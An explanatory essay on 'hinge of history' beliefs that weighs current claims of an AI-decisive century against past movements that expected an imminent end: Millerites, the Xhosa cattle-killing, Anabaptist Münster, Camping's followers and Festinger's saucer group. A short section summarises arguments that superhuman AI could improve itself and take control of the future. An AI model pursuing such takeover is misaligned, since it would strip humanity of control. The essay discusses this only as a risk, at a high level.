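# Past movements that believed their era was decisive, and how their actions fared

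## What does it mean to think one's own era is decisive, and how can acting on it be judged?

Some people believe that they live at a decisive moment in history, when people's actions will shape the long-run future more than at almost any other time. Philosophers discuss this belief under the name "hinge of history", but the belief is much older than the name. In the third century BCE, Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin, urged him to conquer the rival Chinese states without delay because "this is the one moment in 10,000 ages" (quoted in William MacAskill's 2020 paper *Are we living at the hinge of history?*). Today the belief is mostly about artificial intelligence (AI), and people who hold it have changed careers and moved large sums of money because of it. Earlier groups acted on similar beliefs long enough ago that we can now see the results.

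### The hinge of history

The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history", and in *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He pointed to the speed of scientific and technological change, and to the prospect that humanity could spread across the galaxy if it survived the next few centuries. In a talk at the Oxford Union in 2015 he added that there may be no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, in which case a failure on Earth would be a failure everywhere. MacAskill, who collected these remarks, observes that Parfit asserted the claim in his books without arguing for it.

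To make the idea precise enough to guide action, MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good that a unit of resources can do if spent directly at that time rather than invested. The hinge-of-history claim is then that the present is the time, or one of the few times, when actions most affect the long-run future. MacAskill words the claim more strictly, to mean that people alive today are among the most influential (the top million, say) of the astronomical number who will ever live.

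Under this definition, influentialness depends on what people could be expected to achieve, whatever they go on to do. MacAskill imagines someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become and had the chance to talk him out of politics, but didn't take it. That person was highly influential despite changing nothing. Influentialness also depends on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer who could have altered the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time without being influential. Influence also varies between people as well as between periods, since a poor farmer in the Central African Republic today has no access to whatever opportunities a rich donor has.

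### Danger, influence and nearness

Parfit wrote in 2011 that humanity, if it acts wisely, will survive "its most dangerous and decisive period". Danger and decisiveness are separate properties, and a period can have one without the other. People who attribute both to their own era usually also hold a belief about timing.

An era can be dangerous without being influential. MacAskill discusses a view he calls the Time of Perils, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, humanity has the technology to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to handle it safely, and the risk will fall once it gains that wisdom. This supports the hinge claim only if the danger is unusual and people can reduce it. If later centuries will be more dangerous, someone who wants to help may be able to do more then. If the danger stays high for ever, humanity probably has a short future, so there is less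 to save. If nobody can reduce the danger, knowing about it gives no one a reason to act differently.

Conversely, a moment could be the most influential in history even if nobody died. In what MacAskill calls value lock-in, people invent a technology that lets whoever is alive at the time impose their values on civilisation indefinitely.

When the decisive moment will come is a separate question. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival, published his own forecast in *Broad Timelines* in March 2026 with Forethought, an AI strategy research group. He estimates when AI will be doubling the pace of science and will be powerful enough to take over the world if its aims went wrong. His median date is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. So a person can think it likely that AI will transform the world and have very little idea when. The expected date greatly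 affects what people do. Someone who expects the crisis next spring will not train students or found a field of research, because both take years to produce results.

MacAskill and Taylor argue in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note they describe as rough, that a nearer crisis does not obviously give people more power over it. A near crisis attracts less competing effort, so each contribution may count for more, but a distant one leaves time to build up money, people and understanding. They tentatively estimate that work to prevent an AI takeover does most good if AI research becomes fully automated within two to ten years, while work to improve a future without a takeover does most good if automation takes more than ten.

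### Why people say that AI makes this century decisive

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of AI, made the argument in its starkest form. They argued that a machine with more than human intelligence could improve itself, overtake all of humanity, and gain the power to determine the future according to its own goals or those of whoever controlled it. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss, at about one in six. He attributed almost two-thirds of that risk to AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones.

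Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reached a similar conclusion from economic history. In *The "most important century" blog post series* (2021), he explains that for most of history more resources supported more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas produced more resources. That loop broke about two hundred years ago, when growing wealth began to make people richer instead of more numerous. AI that could do scientific research would restore the loop, since the extra resources would buy more AI, and growth could then accelerate until civilisation reached the limits of what technology allows. Karnofsky thought such AI more likely than not to arrive this century. By "most important" he explicitly means both that big events will happen and that people now living can affect enormous numbers of others, "if we can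 make sense of the situation enough to find helpful actions". That condition resembles the knowledge requirement in MacAskill's definition, and it may be why Karnofsky advises readers to take "robustly good actions" and otherwise to put themselves in a better position to act later.

MacAskill's own view has shifted since 2020, when he concluded that the hinge claim was quite unlikely to be true, largely because the present is one short stretch of a possibly immense history. In a February 2025 interview, he told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with social impact, that he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI arriving within three to five years. He called the next five or ten years "a special time", arguing that investment is taking AI from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He also acknowledged that superforecasters,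 people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, do not share many of his views.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the fuller case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published the following month. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. On current trends, they estimate, AI research effort would still be growing at least 25-fold a year when it matched the human total. They conclude that a century's worth of technological progress would probably fit into less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Human judgement and institutions would not speed up to match. Some remedies, such as agreements to share power, may be feasible only before the acceleration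 begins, so people would lose the chance to use them if they waited for better AI to solve everything.

This is a strong reason to think that the coming years would be unusual if the trends hold, but a weaker reason to call them the most influential ever, since people at an extraordinary moment may still not know which actions help. MacAskill had raised this possibility in a 2019 post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. He noted that altruists at a transformative moment might be so poor at predicting consequences that they would do better to save their resources for wiser successors.

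### Spend now or invest

Compound returns favour saving. One dollar that earns 5% a year grows to about $17,000 in 200 years. Harris, in a *Summary* of MacAskill's paper, points out that these are real returns, so the money would buy what $17,000 buys today. MacAskill calculates that if the return exceeds the growth of the world economy by one percentage point, the fund's share of that economy becomes seven times as large over the same period. Someone who cares equally about people in every century, and who thinks civilisation might last for billions of years, loses very little by waiting 200 years.

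The heirs may also choose better. Suppose a donor today has a 60% chance of picking the right use for a unit of resources, and an heir would have an 80% chance. If the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the donor should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units of value to let the heir decide. MacAskill also counts recruiting people who share one's aims as investment, so the choice he describes applies to how people spend their working lives as well as their money.

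Spending now is therefore justified only if a dollar spent today does as much good as $17,000 would do in two centuries, leaving aside the risk of losing the fund and the way returns shrink as spending grows. If the hinge claim is true, today's opportunities are good enough to meet that condition. Spending now would also be justified if a catastrophe were to leave no one to benefit from the fund later.

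Karnofsky and MacAskill disagree about how likely this hypothesis must be to justify acting on it. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy was making "very large decisions about large amounts of money and talent" based on the hypothesis. He was not convinced that Open Philanthropy should act the same way if the chance were only 0.1%, but he thought the real chance was much higher. In a 2019 post, MacAskill found it plausible that, even at 0.1%, altruists should put significant resources into whatever would be best if the hypothesis were true. Their disagreement stems from the unsolved problem of how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous stake.

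### Four earlier cases

Millenarian movements, which expect the world to be totally transformed soon, usually by divine action, have often set a date for the end, and members have given up property and work to prepare for it. After the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, some of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned to put atomic energy under international control, by a body with authority over nations, and some called for a world government. Cold War planners organised civil defence, non-military measures such as warning, shelter and evacuation, hoping more people would survive a nuclear attack. In the 1990s, programmers and managers around the world worked to find and fix the Y2K bug in computer systems before 1 January 2000, because programs that stored only the last two digits of a year might read 2000 as 1900.

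The four groups believed different things. Millenarians who named a day claimed that the event was both near and decisive. Many atomic scientists thought the next few years would settle whether the world had an arms race, which is a claim about influence. Civil defence planners needed to believe only that war was possible, not that it would come by a certain date. The Y2K programmers knew their exact date and needed no view about the course of history. The four cases are therefore not equally useful as evidence about the hinge claim, but all are relevant as evidence about how people behave when they fear a disaster and must act before it comes.

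### Four tests and a formula

Four questions make such different cases comparable. Was the danger real? Was the timing right? Was the action sensible given the information available at the time? What did the action leave behind if the predicted event never happened?

A danger can be real and never materialise, so the absence of a disaster does not settle whether the danger was real. Better evidence comes from near misses, or from faults that engineers found and could show to be harmful. Timing should be judged separately, because a group can be right about a threat but wrong by decades about its date. People then make sacrifices too early, and the threat loses credibility. Ord writes in *Broad Timelines* that most people take a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event has not happened.

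Whether an action was sensible depends on what people could have known. Ord gives the example of a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as usual because the experts also find it credible that it won't. There is an 80% chance that the town would be fine, but the mayor's reasoning would be just as bad if it were. The last question is about retained value, the benefit a precaution still provides if the feared event never comes. For example, a shelter can be used as a cellar, but farmers who left their crops in the field because they expected the world to end are left without a harvest.

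A short formula connects these questions. A precaution pays if

**p × r × L + V > C**

where *p* is the chance of the disaster, *r* the share of the loss that the precaution removes, *L* the size of the loss, *V* the retained value and *C* the cost. Take a disaster with a 5% chance of happening that would cost 1,000 units, and a precaution that removes 40% of the loss, leaves nothing useful behind and costs 15. The expected gain is 0.05 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 20. That exceeds the cost by 5, so acting is right. Yet 19 times in 20 no disaster comes, and the 15 units look wasted.

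Small changes to the inputs can reverse the answer:

| Case | Expected gain, with retained value | Cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 20 | 15 | Yes |
| Chance of disaster 2% instead of 5% | 8 | 15 | No |
| Precaution removes 25% of the loss instead of 40% | 12.5 | 15 | No |
| Chance 2%, but retained value of 10 | 18 | 15 | Yes |

Estimating each term requires judgement. The chance *p* must cover only the period for which the precaution lasts, so an error of timing can make the precaution useless. Food that keeps for two years is no help in a war that comes in the tenth. The cost *C* includes the good that the same resources would have done elsewhere or later, so estimating it again involves comparing spending with investing. People tend to argue about *p* and neglect *r*, although even a certain disaster justifies no precaution if nobody can soften it. The value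 of *r* can be negative if the measure makes the disaster worse or more likely.

*L* causes the most trouble, because a large enough loss lets almost any probability justify almost any sacrifice. A believer who sets *L* to eternal damnation can justify the sacrifice without calculating anything. MacAskill concedes that nobody has a good theory of how to evaluate tiny probabilities of enormous value. Until someone does, a huge *L* is a reason to demand better evidence for *p* and *r*, since the whole case then depends on two small numbers that are easy to invent.

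### When nothing happens

Successful prevention leaves no visible disaster, so it looks unnecessary afterwards. This is called the preparedness paradox. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a fault is harmless and a 50% chance that it will certainly cause a disaster unless repaired. Engineers attempt a repair that works nine times in ten, and no disaster follows. The observer should now think there is a 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or about 47%, chance that the fault was dangerous, barely less than before. If nobody had attempted a repair, the absence of a disaster would have shown that the fault was harmless. The best evidence about a threat therefore comes from people who faced it and did little about it.

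People can also use the paradox as an easy excuse. When a predicted disaster does not happen, those who raised the alarm can claim that their warnings prevented it, and a sect may say that its prayers did. Such a claim is credible only if there is independent evidence that the threat existed and an explanation of how the action could have stopped it.

A good outcome also does not prove that a decision was good. Someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely was still reckless, and in the worked example an official who refused to spend the 15 units would look prudent 19 times in 20. Psychologists call judging decisions by their results outcome bias. It does the most harm where disasters are rare. Over twenty independent threats like the one in the example, precautions would cost 300 units and save 400 on average, but nearly all the saving would come from the one or two threats that struck.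 An auditor who looked at the others would recommend cutting the precautions.

Results are informative when there are enough of them. Suppose planners put the chance of disaster at 5% in each of a hundred unrelated cases, and took precautions that could soften a disaster but not prevent one. If their estimate was right, the chance of seeing no disasters at all would be about 0.6%. So if none occurred, the planners probably overestimated the risk.

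## What did believers in an imminent end give up, and what did it cost them?

When a millenarian movement's date passes and nothing happens, its members are left with their losses, minus whatever their preparations are still worth. These losses vary widely. In 1844 the Millerites, in the north-eastern United States, gave up property and part of a harvest. In 1856 and 1857 most Xhosa households in southern Africa killed their cattle. In 1534 Anabaptists in the German city of Münster drove out neighbours who refused baptism. In 2011 followers of the American radio preacher Harold Camping spent their savings on advertising the end of the world. Famous cases like these overstate the usual losses, because congregations that expected the end, waited quietly and went home left few records.

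### How Miller arrived at a date

William Miller, a farmer and preacher in upstate New York, calculated the date of the world's end from a verse in the Book of Daniel: "Unto two thousand and three hundred days; then shall the sanctuary be cleansed." He read each day as a year, and the cleansing as the purification of the earth at Christ's return. He counted from 457 BCE, when he believed a Persian king had ordered the rebuilding of Jerusalem. Since 2,300 − 457 = 1,843, he expected the end between March 1843 and March 1844.

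The period in which Miller expected Christ's return ended on 21 March 1844. Miller admitted his error after a month, according to Christianity Today, but some followers pointed to a verse in Habakkuk about a vision that would "tarry". They also noticed an error in the calculation. The calendar has no year zero, so 2,300 full years from 457 BCE end in 1844. Samuel Snow, a Millerite preacher, argued that Christ would return on the Day of Atonement, the tenth day of the seventh month in the Jewish calendar, which he placed on 22 October. Miller accepted the new date only in the last weeks before it.

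The correction about the year zero was arithmetically sound and probably made the forecast look more reliable than it was. But it did not test the assumptions that the verse referred to the end of the world, that a day meant a year, or that the count began in 457 BCE.

### What the Millerites gave up

In early October 1844, the preacher George Storrs urged readers of a Millerite newspaper to "Venture now, and venture all." *The Prophetic Faith of Our Fathers, vol. 4*, by the Adventist historian LeRoy Froom, describes believers selling property to pay for spreading the warning. They also settled their debts, and some helped poorer believers settle theirs. American Heritage's *The Trumpeter Of Doomsday* reports that many gave away or abandoned property and some let their crops go to ruin. Mass Moments' *October 22, 1844* describes a man in Harvard, Massachusetts, who sold his cows at a heavy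 loss because he expected nobody would be there to care for them.

Nobody knows how many Millerites sold everything they owned. In GBH's *Maybe you noticed the world didn't end in 1844* (2015), which draws on the Harvard historian David Holland, only "some" did. According to the encyclopedia entry *Millerites*, commitment varied widely among thousands of people, most of whom had heard the warning only recently. Froom belonged to a church that grew out of the movement, so he had reason to show its founders as honourable, while critics had reason to show them as fools. Both sides report sales of property, so that part of the story is fairly secure.

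The evidence for other stories is much weaker. Mass Moments presents as fact that Millerites sewed white "ascension robes" to wear to heaven, but an account from Dartmouth College treats the robes as something people heard about their neighbours. Mass Moments also dates the great comet that excited believers to the spring of 1844, while the Dartmouth account and astronomers place it in early 1843. That error gives reason to doubt its claim about the robes. Francis Nichol, an Adventist writer who searched for contemporary evidence of the robes in the 1940s, found none that he considered reliable, and later historians have generally agreed with him.

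Newspapers also claimed that Millerism had filled the asylums. Ronald and Janet Numbers examined the claim in *The Disappointed* (1987), a volume of essays on the movement. Asylum doctors did blame Millerism for some admissions. But doctors at the time believed that religious excitement caused insanity, so they readily recorded it as the cause when a disturbed patient talked about the Second Coming. In the same volume, David Rowe found that Millerites differed little from their neighbours in wealth or occupation.

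In material terms, then, most families probably suffered a poor winter, and a minority lost a farm or a business. A few preparations did some good, since believers repaid their creditors and helped poorer members. Adventists also tell of Leonard Hastings, a New Hampshire farmer who left his potatoes in the ground as a sign of faith. Blight rotted the potatoes his neighbours had dug and stored, but his own, dug late, were sound. The story is a pious one, and even if it is true, his crop survived by luck.

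### The Xhosa cattle-killing

The Xhosa, a cattle-keeping people in what is now South Africa's Eastern Cape, suffered far more. By the 1850s they had lost much of their land to the British Cape Colony. In the war of 1850 to 1853, imperial troops burned crops and seized herds, leaving many households without cattle or seed corn. Then lungsickness, a cattle disease with no cure, arrived with bulls shipped from Europe. It killed as many as 100,000 Xhosa cattle, including 2,400 of the 2,500 owned by one chief, Phatho.

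In April 1856 a teenage girl named Nongqawuse reported that she had met two strangers at a river, who gave the names of men long dead. They said that the whole nation would rise from the dead if people slaughtered all their cattle, which witchcraft had tainted. People were also to stop cultivating and prepare new grain pits, houses and cattle folds. Healthy cattle would then come out of the ground, the old would become young, and everyone would have plenty. Her uncle Mhlakaza took the message to the chiefs, and the Xhosa king, Sarhili, supported it.

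Peires (1987), in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, estimates that about 85% of adult Xhosa men killed their cattle and destroyed their corn over thirteen months. He estimates that 400,000 cattle were slaughtered and 40,000 people starved to death. At least another 40,000 left home to look for food, and 29,142 people had registered for labour in the Cape Colony by the end of 1857. The colonial government gave almost all the remaining Xhosa land to white settlers or to its African allies.

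These totals are estimates, because nobody counted the dead. Peires takes the figure of 40,000 from a Cape newspaper of March 1858 and from a bishop, and finds that it agrees with his own estimate. Daily Dispatch's *Disease and dispossession the catalyst behind great cattle killing* (2026) repeats it, but gives a range of 300,000 to 400,000 for the cattle. Ashforth (1991), in *The Xhosa Cattle Killing and the Politics of Memory*, writes only of tens of thousands of deaths. The scale is not in doubt, but agreement between later writers is weak evidence for the exact totals if they rely on the same early figures.

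### Why so many obeyed

Some of the killing made economic sense. A household could not eat the meat of a lungsick animal or legally sell the hide of one that had died of the disease, so an owner who expected to lose his herd did better to slaughter early. Sarhili at first kept his corn and seems to have killed only from the infected herds. In the formula, *C* was low for a sick cow but much higher for the grain that might have fed a family after it lost its cattle, even though drought and blight had already damaged the crop.

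Peires (1986), in *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, tested the connection with disease by comparing chiefdoms. Chief Anta's herds, high in the mountains, never caught lungsickness, and his was the only chiefdom that refused completely to take part. Chief Feni opposed the killing for almost a year, but began to slaughter when the disease reached his own cattle in April 1857, although the prophecy had already failed several times. But the Mfengu, African allies of the colony, reported losing 90% or more of their cattle, and almost all of them refused to take part. Peires concludes that the disease was necessary for the movement but not sufficient. Nicholas (2025), replying to the historian JJ Klaas in a South African newspaper, calls the disease a contributory factor and doubts that it alone could have caused tens of thousands of deaths.

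The belief also fitted what people already thought. The Xhosa regarded the dead as still present and able to send sickness as a punishment, and missionaries had been preaching resurrection for forty years. Peires calls the movement's beliefs "neither irrational nor atavistic", by which he means they followed from premises most Xhosa shared. This is a defence of the believers' reasoning, but it does not make the decision a good one. Some people who shared the premises still checked the claim. Mjuza, whose father had been a famous prophet, was ready to believe Nongqawuse until he visited her and decided she was a fake.

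At first, believers could comply and still keep some of the value of their herds. Several reports from the first months describe people selling their cattle, since the aim was to get rid of tainted animals. When the dead failed to appear in mid-August 1856, Sarhili blamed the sales and said the cattle should have been sacrificed. From then on, believers refused to sell live animals at a proper price, and instead sacrificed them and sold the hides for almost nothing. The first failure therefore led them to a more complete sacrifice, just as the southern spring planting season was beginning.

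### Who was responsible?

The colony's governor, Sir George Grey, claimed that the Xhosa chiefs had planned the famine to drive their people into war. Many Xhosa have blamed Grey, believing that he tricked their ancestors. In his 1985 article *The Late Great Plot*, Peires dismisses the first theory but acknowledges that many colonial documents appear to support it. He does not accept the second literally either. But according to Kros (2022), in *Jeff Peires Reprises 'The Dead Will Arise' for History in Public Life*, he thinks it expresses the larger truth that Grey belonged to the system that had made the Xhosa desperate and used their starvation to speed up the conquest.

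Critics have challenged Peires on several points. Helen Bradford argues that historians have paid too little attention to Nongqawuse herself and to what the prophecies criticised in Xhosa society. *The African perspective of the 1856/1857 cattle-killing movement* (Sirayi, 1991) objects that nearly all the theories in white scholarship, including the lungsickness theory, place the root cause in the Xhosa themselves. *Raising the dead* (Davies, 2007) disputes Peires's claim that Mhlakaza was the same man as a Christian convert who had worked for an archdeacon. The evidence for the vision itself is thin. Peires calls William Gqoba's account the only reliable one, but it dates from 1888, and *A great debate* (Bradford and Qotole) points out that Gqoba's first readers regarded it as open to challenge.

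The dispute over Grey's guilt affects how much of the loss can be blamed on the prophecy. Destroying the food caused the famine, whatever Grey's guilt. But fewer people would have died after the same mistake if they had had more land and a government willing to feed them. They lost their land because Grey decided to take it.

### Coercion in Münster

The Anabaptists who took control of Münster did much of the harm to people who did not share their belief in an imminent end. Anabaptists, many of them pacifists, rejected infant baptism and baptised adults who professed their faith. Governments across the Holy Roman Empire executed them. In February 1534 Anabaptist sympathisers won control of Münster's city council. Jan Matthijs, a baker from Haarlem whom followers regarded as a prophet, taught that God would destroy the wicked by Easter and spare only Münster, the New Jerusalem.

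At the end of February, armed men told the inhabitants to accept baptism or leave. Those who refused left in the winter cold without their property, and others accepted baptism to keep their homes. The prophets ordered everyone to hand over their money, and they burned books other than the Bible. On Easter Day, Matthijs rode out against the prince-bishop's besieging army with a handful of men, and the soldiers killed him.

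His successor, a young tailor named Jan van Leiden, introduced compulsory polygamy and had himself proclaimed king. When some of the men rebelled over the marriages, he had dozens of them executed. Bernhard Rothmann, the city's leading preacher, justified the violence in a tract on vengeance in December 1534. He argued that God's people had so far had a duty to suffer patiently, but that this age was ending and they should now take up the sword to punish the ungodly before Christ returned. Believers thus set aside an ordinary moral rule because they believed history had reached its last stage. This belief also made dissent more serious, since they thought a sinner in the holy city endangered everyone's salvation.

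By the spring of 1535 the inhabitants were starving. Many fled, but the besiegers killed men who came out and left women and children stranded between the lines. In June the bishop's troops entered the city and massacred most of the remaining defenders. The best witness from inside is Heinrich Gresbeck, a carpenter who escaped and showed the besiegers a way in. He had good reason to portray himself as an unwilling captive, and the other main accounts come from the movement's enemies. Even so, the expulsions, the executions and polygamy are well established. As in the Xhosa case, people outside the movement caused many of the deaths.

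### Did Camping's followers mean it?

Economists used Harold Camping's prediction to test whether people who announce the end of the world believe what they say. Camping ran Family Radio, a Christian broadcasting network in Oakland, California. He dated Noah's flood to 4990 BCE, added 7,000 years, and concluded that God would take true believers up to heaven on 21 May 2011 and destroy the world five months later. Family Radio paid for thousands of billboards about the prediction, and Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transit worker in New York, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements for it.

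In *The economics of faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) offered members of the group a choice between $5 at once, before the date, and a larger sum, up to $500, about four weeks later, after it had passed. A member who expected to leave the earth on 21 May had no use for the later payment, but one who professed the belief only for company or comfort could quietly choose it. The comparison group was Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ's return but set no date. Their answers showed how people with related beliefs valued a delayed payment, and whether they trusted the researchers to pay.

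Most of the Adventists would wait for a modest extra amount, but nearly all of Camping's followers took $5 now over $500 later. If a person cares only about the money and trusts the payment, that choice implies they see less than a 1% chance of being around to spend the $500. The economists had modelled faith as a good whose demand depends on its price, but raising the price a hundredfold barely reduced demand.

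Although the experiment involved only a few dozen people, it is good evidence that the followers were sincere. It is weaker evidence that they were certain, because a follower who thought the prediction had an even chance of being right might still have refused the $500 for fear that betting against God would lose him his place in heaven. The sum was also tiny compared with what some had already given. Both explanations require real belief, so neither fits the idea that the followers were only pretending. Their sincerity helps explain their losses, since a person who was pretending would have kept something back.

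### When a sacrifice is final

| Case | Could people recover what they gave up? | Who bore the cost? | Could doubters refuse or leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millerites | Usually, though some lost farms or savings | Believers and their families | Yes, at some social cost |
| Xhosa | Rarely, once a household had neither cattle nor grain | Nearly everyone, including children and unbelievers | Some refused, under threat of violence |
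| Münster | No, for the dead; little, for the expelled | Believers, doubters and expelled neighbours | At first, by losing their property; later only at great danger |
| Camping's followers | Partly, through further work | Believers and their families | Yes |

The groups treated doubters differently largely because of what their prophecies required. Miller and Camping predicted that God would act whatever anyone did, so an unbelieving neighbour could not delay the event. Nongqawuse's prophecy depended on everyone's obedience. The new cattle could not rise until the last of the old ones had died, so in believers' eyes a man who kept his herd was keeping his neighbours hungry and preventing their dead parents from returning. The Xhosa called the believers "soft", meaning that they yielded to the common will, and the unbelievers "hard". As the predicted dates passed, believers tried to kill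 the unbelievers' cattle and destroy their gardens, and the conflict split families. Smith Mhala, the unbelieving son of a believing chief, said that he would kill his father before he killed his cattle.

Whether a sacrifice can be prudent also depends on what the prophecy says. When the end is expected to come regardless of what people do, a farmer who brings in his harvest loses only a few days' work if the prediction is right, and can feed his family through the winter if it is wrong. Even a believer who is 95% sure should dig his potatoes, unless leaving them in the ground achieves something in itself. Some Millerites thought it did, because an unharvested field showed their neighbours they were serious. Selling property to pay for warnings had a similar purpose. These reasons could justify giving up a great deal, but they do not require a family to give up its last food or savings.

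Irreversible sacrifice is a separate type of mistake because the harm is not proportional to the amount given up. Suppose a herd of 20 cattle grows by 15% a year. If the owner kills half of it, the herd recovers in about five years, but if he kills all of it, he can't rebuild without outside help. If he has also destroyed his grain, his family may starve before help arrives. The last few animals and the seed corn are worth far more to the household than the first few animals it gives up, so sacrificing them should require much stronger evidence.

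A group can get some of that evidence by acting in stages. After the August prophecy failed, Xhosa believers who had killed only sick cattle could still have planted and kept the rest of their herds. Chief Phatho's men bought new spades and hoes for the world to come, but they refused to plant that spring and kept no seed, so they had nothing to plant when the prophecy failed.

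## What happens to a movement when its predicted end does not come?

When the dead failed to rise in August 1856, many Xhosa believers responded by sacrificing more. Social psychologists explain such behaviour by arguing that people who have given up a lot for a belief may hold it more firmly after events disprove it, and may try to convert others. The best-known example is a flying-saucer group near Chicago in 1954. In 2025 a researcher who had read the original notes argued that the psychologists who studied the group had badly misreported what happened.

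### The flood of December 1954

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, Illinois, believed that beings from other planets sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. According to these messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, but flying saucers would rescue her followers first. Her chief followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. Charles lost his job that December for promoting Martin's teachings too aggressively.

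Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, learned of the prediction from a newspaper and joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) describes how the followers waited through the night of 20 December for a saucer that never came. Early the next morning Martin wrote down a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off. Members who had been turning reporters away now contacted the press themselves. According to the psychologists, the committed followers kept their faith and began to seek converts in earnest.

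Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs or actions contradict one another. A man who has lost his job because he believed a flood was coming cannot easily admit that he was wrong, and he cannot pretend that the flood came. But he can look for people who agree with him, and each new convert makes the belief seem more likely to be true. The psychologists expected believers to seek converts only if five conditions were met. Members must believe deeply enough to act, and must have made commitments that are hard to undo. The prediction must be specific, and events must clearly refute it. Believers must also have one another's support.

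### What Kelly found in the archive

Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan were closed to researchers until early 2025, according to Bunk's *It’s One of the Most Influential Social Psychology Studies Ever*. One newly opened box contained the observers' notes, telephone logs and copies of Martin's messages. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Thomas Kelly (2025) used these records to argue that the group had sought converts well before the predicted date and gave up the prophecy soon after it passed.

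Kelly's evidence about the earlier recruiting is strong. In April 1954 Martin recorded messages telling her to spread the news. The psychologists wrote that nobody had published Laughead's August letter about the flood, but the magazine *Roundhouse* printed it in September and a second letter in October. Martin also annoyed parents and the police by teaching local schoolchildren. Some of his other evidence is less clear. On 18 December Riecken noted "a great deal of proselytizing", but by then a saucer had already missed its first appointment, so the psychologists could count this as a response to disappointment.

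Kelly also shows how far the observers interfered. Martin's followers took Riecken for a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. After the saucers failed to arrive, Riecken pressed members to admit it and mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation. He then went outside and asked Laughead for help with his doubts. Laughead's answer fits Festinger's theory: "I've turned my back on the world. I can't afford to doubt." When Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts had gone, Martin brightened and wrote a message saying the flood had been called off.

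Another observer, Elizabeth Williams, invented a dream about being rescued from a flood, which Martin took as independent confirmation. Williams also faked messages from space and told a psychologist who had come to check on the Laugheads' children to drop her investigation. Nobody can now know what the group would have done without the observers, who made up about a third of it.

### Did the believers give up?

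On Christmas Day an observer found the members waiting for a sign and saw no recruiting. The group soon dispersed. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". She later taught for decades as Sister Thedra, but Kelly found no defence of the flood prophecy in the 24 volumes of teachings that her later followers compiled.

In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, says that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting. Gulyas points out that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO belief after the prophecy failed. He and Kelly partly disagree about which belief should count. Kelly counts only the prophecy and the message that explained its failure, noting that the psychologists never expected disappointed Millerites to abandon Christianity as a whole. By that standard, the belief ended quickly.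 But the Laugheads still trusted such predictions in May 1955, when they waited for another saucer on the word of a different medium.

Kelly also overstates his case when he writes that Martin recanted. She denied having held the belief, which is different from admitting that it was wrong. Laughead offered the same magazine a weak reinterpretation, suggesting that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted".

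Kelly's most serious charge is that the three psychologists knew their claims were false. They certainly left out recruiting that they had recorded, and they hid how much Riecken had steered events. In the 1956 book, only eight of the 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing were heavily committed, but a year later Festinger described a group of 25 to 30 who "believed completely". All this is good evidence of misrepresentation, but weaker evidence that the psychologists disbelieved their own theory, because people often argue selectively for things they believe.

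The group may have collapsed for reasons other than the failed prophecy, so its collapse isn't clear evidence against the theory either. The police were threatening Martin's household, and a court was considering whether Laughead was insane. Kelly himself cites a historian who found that saucer clubs of the period often lasted only a few months, even without a failed prophecy.

### Dissonance in the laboratory

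Cognitive dissonance theory no longer depends on the study of Martin's group. The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones defend the theory in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a post that the site QOSHE republished. They point to thousands of later experiments, and add that Festinger never claimed that belief would always intensify or that the effect would be permanent. In a 1975 experiment, Christians read an article that denied Jesus was the son of God. Those who accepted the article as genuine believed in his divinity more strongly after reading it.

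Some of the laboratory evidence is also in doubt. In a common experiment, students write an essay against their own opinion, and researchers remind some of them that they are free to refuse. Those students have no excuse for writing what they don't believe, so they should feel more dissonance and change their minds more. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) discusses a test of this prediction by 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. Students who wrote against their own opinion did shift their views towards the essay's position, but reminding them that they could refuse made no significant difference.

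The Harmon-Joneses object that even the students who got no reminder felt fairly free. Sleegers and colleagues reply that researchers in nine earlier studies claimed support for the theory although their students felt even freer. They agree that the failure of one method does not refute the theory, but they found that most earlier experiments were very small. The 1983 paper they modelled their test on reported two experiments with 30 people each, and only one produced the effect.

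Even solid laboratory results would be weak evidence of what happens to a movement, because a student who softens her view of tuition fees within an hour does not face a decision like whether to stay in a church.

### Two groups that went into shelters

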